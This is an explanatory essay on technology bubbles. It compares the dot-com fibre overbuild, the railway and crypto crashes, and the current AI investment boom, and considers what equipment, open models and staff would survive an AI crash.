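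Some of the money investors lost went to customers through lower prices. The online shop eToys, for example, deliberately sold at a loss to grow quickly. In February 2000 its market value was $7.7 billion, about 250 times its 1999 revenue of $30 million. It closed in March 2001.

Telecoms companies laid far too much cable, even though demand was growing very fast. A popular claim in the industry was that internet traffic doubled every 100 days, which would multiply it by almost 2,000 in three years. The mathematician Andrew Odlyzko found that it was doubling about once a year, which multiplies it by eight over the same period. Baillie Gifford (2026), an investment firm, cites an estimate that only about 5% of the fibre was in use.

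The cables remained after many of the companies that laid them had failed. Duke University puts the total at over 80 million miles of fibre, much of which was never profitable for its original backers. Global Crossing, which had spent billions of dollars on undersea cables, went bankrupt in 2002, and a new investor bought 61.5% of the reorganised company for $250 million. An owner who buys a network that cheaply can charge low prices and still make a profit. The network engineer William Norton estimates that the wholesale price of an internet connection in the United States fell from about $675 a month per megabit per second in 2000 to $120 in 2003 and $5 in 2010.

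More than half of listed internet companies went bankrupt or disappeared, so patience would not have rescued many investors. Amazon's shares fell 94%, took almost ten years to recover and later reached 41 times their dot-com peak, as Benartzi and Puntoni point out, but even that gain might not have covered an investor's other losses. If someone had put $100 into each of 50 companies at the peak and all except Amazon had failed, the $5,000 would have become $4,100 after a quarter of a century. Google, which made much of the profit from the internet, did not list until 2004.

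How large the AI boom is relative to earlier booms depends on which spending one counts. Baillie Gifford estimates that the largest cloud companies' AI spending in the United States was about 0.7% of GDP in 2025. 虎嗅网's *我们研究了914家AI公司，重新理解了泡沫* (2026) counts all capital expenditure by four technology giants and gets 2.44%, but some of that money goes to other countries and to uses other than AI. A fairer comparison is total investment in information technology, which rose from 3% of American GDP in 1995 to nearly 5% in 2000, according to Ahamed (2026). 虎嗅网 puts investment in information equipment and software at 5.37% now, above its level at the dot-com peak.

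### What a crash would leave behind

*What Kind of Bubble is AI?* (Doctorow, 2023) divides technology bubbles into those that leave something behind and those that don't. A crypto crash would leave some useful things, including free software, new cryptographic methods and mining sites with good electricity connections. The mining machines would be almost worthless because they can do nothing else.

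A crash in Bitcoin's price would make the network itself less secure. A railway can run as well as before after its owners go bankrupt, but Bitcoin's security depends on the price of the coin because miners earn most of their income in new coins. If the price fell 90% from its level on 4 December 2026, a year's new coins would be worth about $0.8 billion instead of $8.3 billion. Many miners would switch off their machines, and it would become cheaper for an attacker to overpower the rest.

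Bitcoin kept working after its price fell by around three quarters between November 2021 and the end of 2022, and the share of Americans who pay with cryptocurrency hardly changed. Well-backed stablecoins could also survive a crash, though their issuers would lose much of the business they get from traders.

An AI crash would leave far more equipment, but much of it would not last. Suppose companies spend $60 billion on chips that last five years and $40 billion on buildings and power connections that last 20. If everything loses value at a steady rate, $30 billion would remain after five years, all of it in buildings and power connections. The same $100 billion spent on fibre that lasts 25 years would still be worth $80 billion. Engineers also learned to increase the capacity of installed fibre by replacing the equipment at each end.

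For a few years, though, the old chips could make AI very cheap. If a chip and its cooling use 1.2 kilowatts and electricity costs 8 cents per kilowatt-hour, running the chip costs about 10 cents an hour. Someone who bought it at a bankruptcy sale could rent it out for 20 cents an hour and make money, even if the previous owner had needed to charge $2 an hour to recover the purchase price.

Users could also keep some of the models, because several developers publish models that anyone can download. A translator with a copy could go on using it after the developer closed. Models like Claude, which customers can use only through a company's service, would be available only if someone kept running them. A buyer would have good reason to run them if customers paid more than the running cost.

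If their companies failed, the people who build AI would mostly find other work in the field. 虎嗅网 reports on a database of 914 companies from fifteen waves of AI investment, in which other firms absorbed 60% to 80% of the companies that failed. Google hired the founders of Character.ai, a chatbot company, in a $2.7 billion licensing deal two years before the company filed for bankruptcy protection in October 2026. The database covers companies prominent enough to appear in industry lists and similar records, so it probably misses many that disappeared without a buyer.

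An AI crash could also do more damage than a crypto crash. The finance professor Itay Goldstein told Penn Today that the harm from a bubble depends on how many people and institutions are exposed to it and how much they have borrowed. Crypto's 2022 crash did little harm to the wider economy, but AI companies and their suppliers have issued more than $680 billion of bonds, 虎嗅网 estimates. When the American railway boom ended in 1873, more than 100 railways went bankrupt and a five-year depression followed (Tiarsmith, 2026, *By 1873, The Railroad Boom Had Built Some Of The Largest Fortunes*). Lenders to those railways at least had a claim on land and track that would last for decades, whereas lenders who accept AI chips as security have only a few years to recover their money.
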